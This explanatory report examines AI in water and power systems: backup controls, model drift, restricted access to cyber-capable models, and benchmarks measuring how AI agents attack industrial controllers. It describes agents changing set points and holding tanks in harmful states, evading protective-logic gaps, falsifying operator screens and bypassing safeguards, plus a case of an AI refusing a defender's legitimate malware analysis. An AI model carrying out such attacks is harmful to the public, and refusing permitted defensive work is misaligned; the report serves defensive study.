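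While the tank is less than 88 percent full, the AI controls how it is filled. If a software fault or an intruder makes the AI try to keep the valve open all night, the backup still closes it at 88 percent. But this guarantee holds only if the three numbers it is based on are correct.

| What is wrong with the assumptions | Highest level after takeover at a reading of 88 percent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 percent |
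| The tank fills at 3 percent a minute | 98 percent |
| The valve takes 5 minutes to close | 99 percent |
| The sensor reads 4 points too low | 98 percent |
| All three at once | The tank overflows |
| The valve sticks open | The tank overflows in about five and a half minutes |

A sensor stuck at 80 percent would be worse, because the backup would never take over at all.

Engineers can allow for bad conditions by making the backup act sooner. To cover the faster filling, the slower valve and the less accurate sensor together, the backup would have to take over at 95 − (3 × 5) − 4 = 76 percent. The AI would then lose the use of another 12 percentage points of the tank's capacity, which would reduce the savings that justified buying it. Measuring the valve's closing time every few months is probably cheaper.

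The backup also needs its own sensor, and the AI must have no way to raise the takeover point.

A backup can stop a tank from overfilling by closing a valve, but some processes cannot be shut off safely. If the town below is short of water, the backup must also protect a minimum level. A grid needs balancing every second, so a backup for Swissgrid's autopilot would have to keep buying control energy. Harm can also occur without breaching any limit, such as when a chemical dose is slightly too low for a month.

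For decisions that can't be reduced to a single number, engineers can test the AI's proposal in a simulation before using it. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that a Korean research institute demonstrated this in December 2025. Seven AI models predict the coagulant dose at one-hour intervals, and the system tries the dose in a virtual copy of the plant before using it in the real one. For power grids, Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which an AI agent checks its own recommendation with standard calculations of what would happen if equipment failed. The laboratory found that language models may ignore instructions, so having separate software run those calculations every time would be safer. Both checks depend on how closely the simulation matches the real plant or grid, so they are weaker than a proof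 about one valve.

### When conditions change

A model's accuracy can fall when conditions no longer resemble its training data, a problem known as model drift. Suppose a dosing model was trained on ten years of river water data, and then ash from a wildfire upstream enters the river. The model will still produce a dose, but the number won't show that it is now unreliable. Changes inside the plant, such as a new filter, can also cause drift.

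Floods, heatwaves and major equipment failures are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Staff are also busiest on those days and least able to check its output. The average accuracy a supplier advertises is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform in these emergencies.

Supporters of AI in operations reply that operators can watch for drift by comparing the model's predictions with later measurements, and return to the plant's older controls when the errors grow too large. This works well for an hourly demand forecast, which can be checked quickly, but badly for a model that predicts generator failures, since a plant may wait years for enough failures to judge it. Runtime assurance limits the physical damage in the meantime, provided that the change causing the drift has not also upset the backup's assumptions. For example, a storm that causes the AI to make errors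 may also fill the tank at 3 percent a minute.

The obvious fix is to retrain the model on new data, as CISA and its partners recommend. The grid specialists in Khuhro's account warn against doing this continuously on a live system, because a control room needs a tested model with reproducible results. An operator can follow both recommendations by retraining a copy, testing it and then replacing the old model on a planned date. Each replacement requires new tests, though, which a small utility will probably leave to its supplier.

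### When many utilities share a supplier

If hundreds of utilities rely on the same few suppliers, one faulty model or update can affect all of them on the same day. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan were a smaller example of the same problem.

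Shared errors are dangerous even when each one is small. Suppose ten neighbouring power companies each have a typical forecast error of 100 megawatts. If they use unrelated methods, some will forecast too high and others too low, and the typical combined error is about √10 × 100 = 316 megawatts. If they all use one model and it misjudges a heatwave, all ten forecasts are wrong in the same direction and the combined error is 1,000 megawatts. The region then needs about three times as much reserve power, even though each company's forecast is as accurate as before.

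A plant can also lose its AI supplier. Lee expects a market correction in AI at some point and asks what would happen to a plant if its AI application became unavailable overnight. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* adds that a government's policy decision can cut off a service as effectively as an attack.

For everyday faults, a good shared supplier is probably still safer than a hundred home-made systems, since it can pay for more testing and sees faults at many plants. To guard against the rare fault that reaches everyone, the supplier can release updates to a few sites first, and operators can run the model on their own computers and refuse an update until they have tested it. Lee also advises asking suppliers for continuity commitments, although a bankrupt company is unlikely to keep them. It would help most if utilities with the same AI had different backups,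 so that a shared fault raised their costs but did not interrupt service.

### Getting back to operation without AI

All these replies assume that the plant can still run without the AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, calls for making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the coalition cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The survey question was about manual operation, and a plant that loses its AI may still have ordinary controllers. But 48 hours is far shorter than the weeks or months that CI Fortify asks operators to plan for, and AI has only begun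 to replace manual skills.

Pendleton and colleagues, in their December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, think little time is left to prevent this dependence. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They propose that governments and companies manage AI's risks now, using established practices for new technology, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They argue that the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of making systems more resilient.

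They also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and communications. If a grid company's recovery plan relied on a model in a distant data centre, a blackout could cut off the software that staff needed to end it. This is a strong reason to keep at least the recovery tools on site, with their own power supply.

The case for using AI also raises the hardest objection to keeping staff as a backup. Steiner writes that balancing the Swiss grid in real time is too complex for people to analyse. If so, staff can't be relied on to take over when the AI fails, and the problem will get worse as the people who did the job by hand retire.

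However, a fallback doesn't have to be as good as the AI. Swissgrid's autopilot saves money by choosing the cheapest offers at the right time. A simple automatic rule could keep the lights on even if it bought more control energy than necessary and paid too much for it. An operator could test such a rule by switching the AI off for a few hours every month, on busy days as well as quiet ones. Each test would lose some of the savings, so managers would be tempted to cancel it. But they would also learn from the extra cost how much they depended on the AI, while they still had staff who remembered how to run the system without it.

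## The case for limiting who can use the most capable models

A data diode or a float switch protects only the plant that installs it, so thousands of utilities would each have to buy their own. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, and each company can change what its model will do for every user within a day. Some people would therefore put the main barrier at those companies, where it would cover both a village waterworks and a national grid without requiring either to do anything.

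Small operators have the most to gain from limits on access. Skilled attackers have left many of them alone because breaking in took more effort than it was worth. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

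Restriction could also give defenders a head start. Repairing a software flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it. Engineers who get a new model several months before intruders have anything comparable can use that time to find and fix flaws. A developer can arrange this early access quickly, while the US government has less capacity to help than it once did. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts.

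### How a developer restricts a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly all the available safeguards. Its rules forbid even vetted security professionals from using Claude to cause physical damage, destroy data or devices on a large scale, or knock services offline, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These rules give the company grounds to close an account, but they won't deter someone who already intends harm.

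Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use separate programs called classifiers to scan requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, because the company can't easily tell a defender's request from an attacker's.

Monitoring can catch what a classifier misses. For example, one question about a pump controller looks ordinary, but a week of questions from the same account may not. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Anthropic's most capable models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs. This is mildly encouraging, but those models were available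 for only part of the period, and the report can cover only misuse that Anthropic detected. People also found harmful uses for the weaker models.

Security workers who need fewer refusals have to prove who they are. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while companies provide details such as a business registration number. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of access:

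| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

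Most infrastructure operators belong in the first level, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the third.

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted organisations. In August, Anthropic widened access to its restricted model by letting customers of certain security products receive finished results from it, such as a suggested patch. These customers can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model.

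### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running it. Utilities also rely on firewalls, so a flaw like this matters to them even if nobody has looked for flaws in their pumps.

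Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access too, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

Few suppliers of industrial control equipment were in this first group. By May they were pressing Anthropic for access, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access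 too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The company had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

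The projects' maintainers had patched 75, or 14 percent, of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

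Anthropic also moved to a public release faster than its statements had suggested. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released one, Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked cybersecurity requests and passed them to a less capable model. Vetted users got the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, but utilities had no say in the timing of the release.

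On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, so it relies on monitoring as well as refusals.

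The order showed that a barrier at the developer can work quickly, but that this speed can also harm defenders. Infrastructure defenders who had come to rely on Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else, as Cyber Security News pointed out. Anthropic was offering the model again by 21 August. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

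### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders could use a version that refused fewer of their requests. A smaller group responsible for securing critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the least.

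OpenAI illustrated its three levels of access with a published software flaw. Defenders often build a working demonstration of a flaw to check whether a repair has worked. The standard model declined to build one and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The version for verified defenders built the demonstration, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it against a live system, which OpenAI reserves for authorised tests. All three levels are supposed to block plainly malicious work, such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

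OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the public GPT-5.5, and did not design it to be much more skilled. A thief who took over an approved account could therefore get help that the public model would refuse. This makes login security an important part of limiting access, and from June OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing.

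OpenAI has opened its programme more widely than Anthropic first did. By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, its current service for defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The Blue level covers common defensive work, and the Red level offers specialised models for riskier jobs. OpenAI has promised Blue to every verified US government body at half the commercial price. A broad programme reaches more small utilities, but it creates more accounts for someone to steal or misuse.

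### The US framework of June 2026

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US government a role in deciding who gets a powerful model first. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified test to identify models with advanced cyber skills. A developer whose model meets the test's threshold can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release.

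The government also asks developers to work with it to choose which partners get early access, so as to protect critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order forbids officials from turning it into a compulsory licence or approval. The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, must also set up a clearinghouse where companies can coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. S&P Global reported that the administration launched one, called Gold Eagle, in July.

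Thirty days is enough for officials to test a model and warn a few large suppliers, but many plants would need longer to install a fix. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is set correctly.

The order to cut off foreign users came ten days later, under separate national-security powers. A developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework is. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

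### What operators have received

In June, Anthropic offered state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in credits. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and the programme could also include large local bodies such as power and water districts, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits to states and utilities affected by attacks on water systems. Then, on 3 September, it promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support around the world, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The access subsidies run for six months.

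On 8 October, Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for operational technology. It gives companies that already protect power grids, water systems and transport models, on-site engineers and threat research. The eleven founding partners include Dragos, the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, and several consultancies. Working through them makes sense because a small water utility is more likely to have a contract with its equipment supplier than a team that can direct an AI model.

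Anthropic's new programme has few results to report yet. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works. Anthropic says it has already offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large operators, for tasks such as scanning code and responding to attacks. It has also tested Claude on a simulated water plant with a US national laboratory. The number of controllers repaired would be a better guide to whether any plant is safer than the number of offers of help.

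Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it isn't clear who will pay for the computing or how partners will test repairs without interrupting a utility's service. Credits also pay for only part of the job, so a town that spends $100,000 of them might find many flaws but have no money for new controllers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that Anthropic concedes infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

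### A lead of four to seven months

A developer can restrict only its own models. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. Restricting access therefore protects utilities only for as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two tests behind the estimate. On 70 separate tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which puts it about four months behind.

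The other test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence skills. The task required 32 steps across a company network with about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model from November 2025, a gap of about seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios, and the range had no defenders.

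Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. A long run on the range cost about $85 with the Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. AISI also found the open models' built-in safeguards largely ineffective.

If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI was unsure they would, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest gains it had measured. Meserole told Congress that such models fit a trend of nearly two years. The two views are compatible, since a large gain can still be predictable, but they suggest head starts of different lengths. If April's gains were exceptional, open models may need longer than usual to match them.

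Even seven months is a short time for fixing industrial equipment. Suppose a manufacturer issues a fix on the day a new closed model appears, and each plant installs it at its yearly maintenance outage. If outages are spread evenly over the year, 33 percent of plants will have installed the fix after four months and 58 percent after seven. If the manufacturer needs three months to prepare the fix, those shares fall to 8 and 33 percent.

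The head start therefore most helps companies that can update their software quickly, such as cloud providers and browser makers. A utility would benefit more from using that time to take exposed controllers off the internet, which requires no patch or AI model.

Restricting access may also help preserve the gap. Distillation can pass on a strong model's skills without its safeguards, and Meserole warned that criminals can then use the copy freely if its maker releases it openly. A rival would find it harder to copy a model that only a few hundred vetted organisations can use than one open to the public. Nobody has measured how long this would delay copying.

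### When refusals stop defenders

The safeguards also block people who are trying to protect a system. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, asked Claude's coding tool to help explain malware that was attacking users of that tool. Claude refused and referred the writer to the verification programme. One case can't show how common the problem is, but Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad. It also warns that even approved users may still get some refusals.

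Vetting takes time that a utility under attack may not have. Braham, the Minnesota town whose water controls were attacked in July, had its plant running again in 90 minutes, while Anthropic aims to decide on basic access within two days. An operator would therefore have to apply before anything went wrong. It would also need to meet security requirements, which from 15 December 2026 will include phishing-resistant logins for basic access.

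A security firm that is itself approved to use the model can spare the utility most of this. The firm's staff use the model on the utility's systems and hand over only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. This is probably the most practical option for a waterworks with no security staff.

### Who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Since they also sell those tools, a company that limits access for good safety reasons can still end up favouring its larger customers. Equipment suppliers were missing from the first Glasswing group, which suggests how easily a developer can overlook an industry it doesn't know well.

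Anthropic says it may turn down applicants if it can't confirm who they are, if a government could compel them to hand over access, or if they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they could exclude a security firm that protects both an army and a power grid, or a utility in a country that Anthropic distrusts. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

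Operators outside the United States, such as European grid companies, would also be exposed to US government decisions if they built their defences around one of these models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, and in June a single US order cut off customers worldwide.

Supporters of restriction can reply that someone has to choose who gets access while a model is too dangerous to release, and that the developer knows the model best. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to host projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, though it would probably decide more slowly.

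### The case for open models

An operator can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending anything to the developer. That fits CISA's advice to keep sensitive data away from outside AI services. Anthropic, by contrast, normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. This could leave a copy of a grid company's network details on Anthropic's servers.

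An open-weight model also keeps working without an internet connection, so operators could still use it during the long isolation that CI Fortify asks them to plan for. An operator can adapt its own copy to unusual equipment, and no company or government can switch that copy off.

AISI accepts that open models have these benefits, but calls their release "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, the developer can do neither, and someone who wants to attack a waterworks can run a copy that nobody monitors.

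Utilities could get much of the benefit even if the newest models weren't open. Reading logs, explaining alarms and checking old control code probably don't require the best model, so an operator could use a slightly older open-weight model on site and hire a vetted firm for the hardest work. However, attackers can also use older open-weight models, and getting past the default passwords on many of the water controllers attacked in July doesn't require Mythos.

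## How far can AI turn access into physical disruption?

To cut off a water supply, an intruder who gets past a default password still has to work out what the controller does, which of its stored values matter, and how to change them so that the plant can't recover by itself. The team that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 needed about six months of reconnaissance.

The urgency of new safeguards depends largely on how far AI now shortens the work of turning access into physical disruption. If reaching a controller rarely leads to physical harm, the shortage of people with industrial expertise still protects plants that have few other defenses, and utilities can wait for maintenance outages to secure their networks. If it often does, any exposed controller could lead to an outage, and it would be urgent to isolate control systems and limit access to the AI models that supply the missing expertise.

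An intruder who gains access to the waterworks pump may still fail to cause harm. The programmable logic controller (PLC) updates its outputs once a second, so if the intruder orders the pump to stop, the program may restart it on the next pass. A changed set point lasts longer but has no effect until the water reaches the new level. That may take an hour, and an operator may notice the change before then. If an overflow pipe or a float switch protects the tank, the change may do no damage.

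### From one step to seven

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third, but these models were the first to complete any of the steps reliably.

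Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office IT sections. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had become the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

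Modest gains at each step can produce a jump like this. If all seven steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, a model that passes each step 57 percent of the time completes 1.3 steps on average and finishes the range in 2 percent of runs. To finish in 30 percent of runs, it has to pass each step 84 percent of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic helps explain how models went within a few months from barely starting the range to completing it.

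With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The task was also easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. But AISI capped the computing each run could use, and it expects models would do better with more.

Completing a range means meeting its designers' objectives, which may not include physical harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which end when a controller accepts a command can misjudge the danger, because the command may not affect the process or the control program may undo it.

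### Real controllers, simulated plants

Zhou and his co-authors therefore connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes, ranging in difficulty from a single tank to four connected tanks. The controllers ran real programs, and the simulated plant responded to their outputs as a real one would, except that nothing could break.

Each AI agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, limited readings from the plant, and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank above 85 percent full. It didn't receive the controller's program or any guide to what its stored values meant. The agent had an hour and 100 actions to achieve the goal. A run succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted for 30 continuous seconds. The researchers judged this from their own records rather than the agent's claims.

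They also checked beforehand that each plant stayed stable for an hour when left alone, and that a script written with full knowledge of the setup could reach the goal. These checks made it unlikely that a run would fail because the test was broken or impossible.

Five models tried each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times, which made 240 runs.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
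|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value used to control the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures came at one of two stages. In 98 runs the agent never obtained a valid reading, and in another 62 it changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the harmful condition. Once an agent could read from a controller, it nearly always managed to change a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers open to such changes, but many older devices in real plants can't check who sends a command either.

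How often the models completed the first step, getting a reading, depended on the equipment. On two of the four controllers, nearly every run got one. On each of the other two, only 12 of 60 runs did, and three of the five models never succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues substituted a simulated controller with one common interface for all four processes, all 60 runs changed a relevant value and 30 reached the goal. They conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows an agent down but shouldn't count as a lasting security barrier. That seems right, since the next model may be more familiar with the device.

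The second hurdle was the process itself. A control program keeps counteracting an intruder's changes, and protective logic activates if conditions get too extreme. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 reached the goal with the single tank, but only 11 of 33 did with the four connected tanks. In the four-tank system, the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full, even though changing one affected the others.

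The protective logic also left gaps. In the single-tank process, the harmful condition began at 85 percent, but forced recovery started only at 90. The heating process had a similar gap between the harmful temperature and the one that triggered a shutdown. In the hardest process, the protection responded to extreme levels in individual tanks but not to a dangerous combination of moderate levels. Engineers can set limits for combinations too, and enforce them with equipment that the same controller doesn't operate.

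### What better readings changed

The researchers then repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed information about the plant, such as intermediate measurements and summaries of recent changes. In the original runs, 38 of the 86 agents that changed a relevant value reached the goal (44.2 percent). With the added information, 57 of 89 did (64.0 percent).

The extra information didn't affect whether the agents got in, since every run in both groups obtained a valid reading. It helped them with the physics, where they had failed before. This supports the case for restricting live readings, though only as a second barrier, because the agents could already change values in the controller. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to make changes, so that a supplier who needs the first doesn't automatically get the second.

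### One model did most of the damage

The overall success rate of 31 percent averages one strong model with four much weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79 percent), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19 percent). GPT 5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only 9 of the 16 combinations.

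An attacker would choose the best available model, so GPT 5.5's result is probably the more relevant one. OpenAI has released stronger models since. Several of the test's rules may also have lowered the agents' scores. The agents couldn't reprogram the controllers, and a run counted as a failure if the model refused to take part.

Other conditions helped the agents. They began with a working connection to the controller, no operator was watching, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test any of the defences they recommend. Most importantly, a simulated tank can stay more than 85 percent full for half a minute without spilling any water. *PLCBench* shows that some models can push a process into a dangerous state and hold it there, but not how often a real service would fail as a result.

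### Tests by security companies

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, published a test of AI models on physical equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated network in a Virginia laboratory that stood in for a factory. The network had hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models only the network's boundaries and no engineering documents.

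The AI models achieved all eight goals that Booz Allen set, and in the last one they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a single foothold gave a model access to fourteen devices, and it recognised that it could command the controllers and falsify what operators saw on their screens.

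Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged their activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. However, the models often found another way. According to Pogorelec, they mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

The "eight out of eight" result counts goals and gives no failure rate, so it can't show how reliable the models are. The models also had to pause for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test is useful evidence of how fast they could get into position, but weaker evidence of what they would have done next. Braham's 90-minute recovery was quick for people, but it took more than five times as long as the models did.

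Other researchers have looked at how attacks are prepared. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report which found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against PLCs used by water utilities. In October, Frenos, which sells security software for industrial networks, tested how well models plan attacks on such systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that month on research pointing to rapid improvement.

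A model that can plan an attack may still fail to carry it out. In the *PLCBench* runs where an agent found and changed a value used to control the process, 45 percent still failed. Frenos also has a commercial interest in utilities worrying about AI. Its tests are best taken as evidence that models can save an attacker study time.

### The office network in front

Many plants have no controllers on the open internet, so an intruder has to get through the office network first, as happened in Ukraine. AI has become better at this step very quickly.

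AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

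*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing for a successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't simply ask for the same help. The network had automated protection but nobody to respond to alarms, and a setup mistake let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI had intended.

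The result can't be combined with those from *PLCBench* to show a complete attack, because Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment and a response team might well have noticed something in 15 hours. But it does make Mythos Preview's failure in April less reassuring. That model got stuck in office IT before it could show what it could do to a control system. Newer models would be less likely to get stuck there, so whatever separates the office from the plant matters more.

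### What attackers have disrupted so far

The clearest real case of AI being used against a water utility comes from January 2026, when an intruder used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to the control systems, but the attempts to get through it failed. Pogorelec reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. Dragos concluded that the AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but had not produced a new method of attack.

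Attackers got much further in Poland on 29 December 2025, when they struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, reported in January 2026 that they had damaged industrial devices and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator. The farms still generated electricity, and the heat stayed on. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write part of the destructive software used against the manufacturer, but AI isn't known to have guided the attack on the energy sites.

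An attacker who can break a device doesn't necessarily know how to make a power system fail. The Polish farms could keep running because their local equipment didn't depend on the lost connection. The grid operator could no longer monitor them, which would matter more on a day when it urgently needed to reduce their output.

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 suggest that this knowledge isn't always necessary. Locking operators out of their PLCs or disconnecting the devices was enough to cause pressure loss or flooding at some utilities. The attackers didn't need to understand how a treatment process works or to hold it in a particular state. AI isn't known to have played a part.

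Pogorelec also mentions a gas-turbine plant in Britain that attackers knocked offline for four days in the same period. It is unclear whether they used AI.

US agencies issued a warning about Siemens controllers in August 2026 that identifies the equipment owners should check. It doesn't establish that a service failed or that AI helped anyone cause a failure, so it adds little to the evidence on how often access leads to disruption.

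### Does expertise still protect?

This record gives some support to the view that industrial expertise still protects infrastructure. No public case shows AI taking an intruder from access to an interrupted service. In Mexico the AI-assisted intruder never reached the controls, and in Poland a capable team damaged equipment at dozens of sites without causing an outage. Even in *PLCBench*, where the agents had a direct connection and no opposition, more than two thirds of runs failed. Failures were most common when the process was complicated, and a regional grid is far more complicated than the four tanks in the benchmark.

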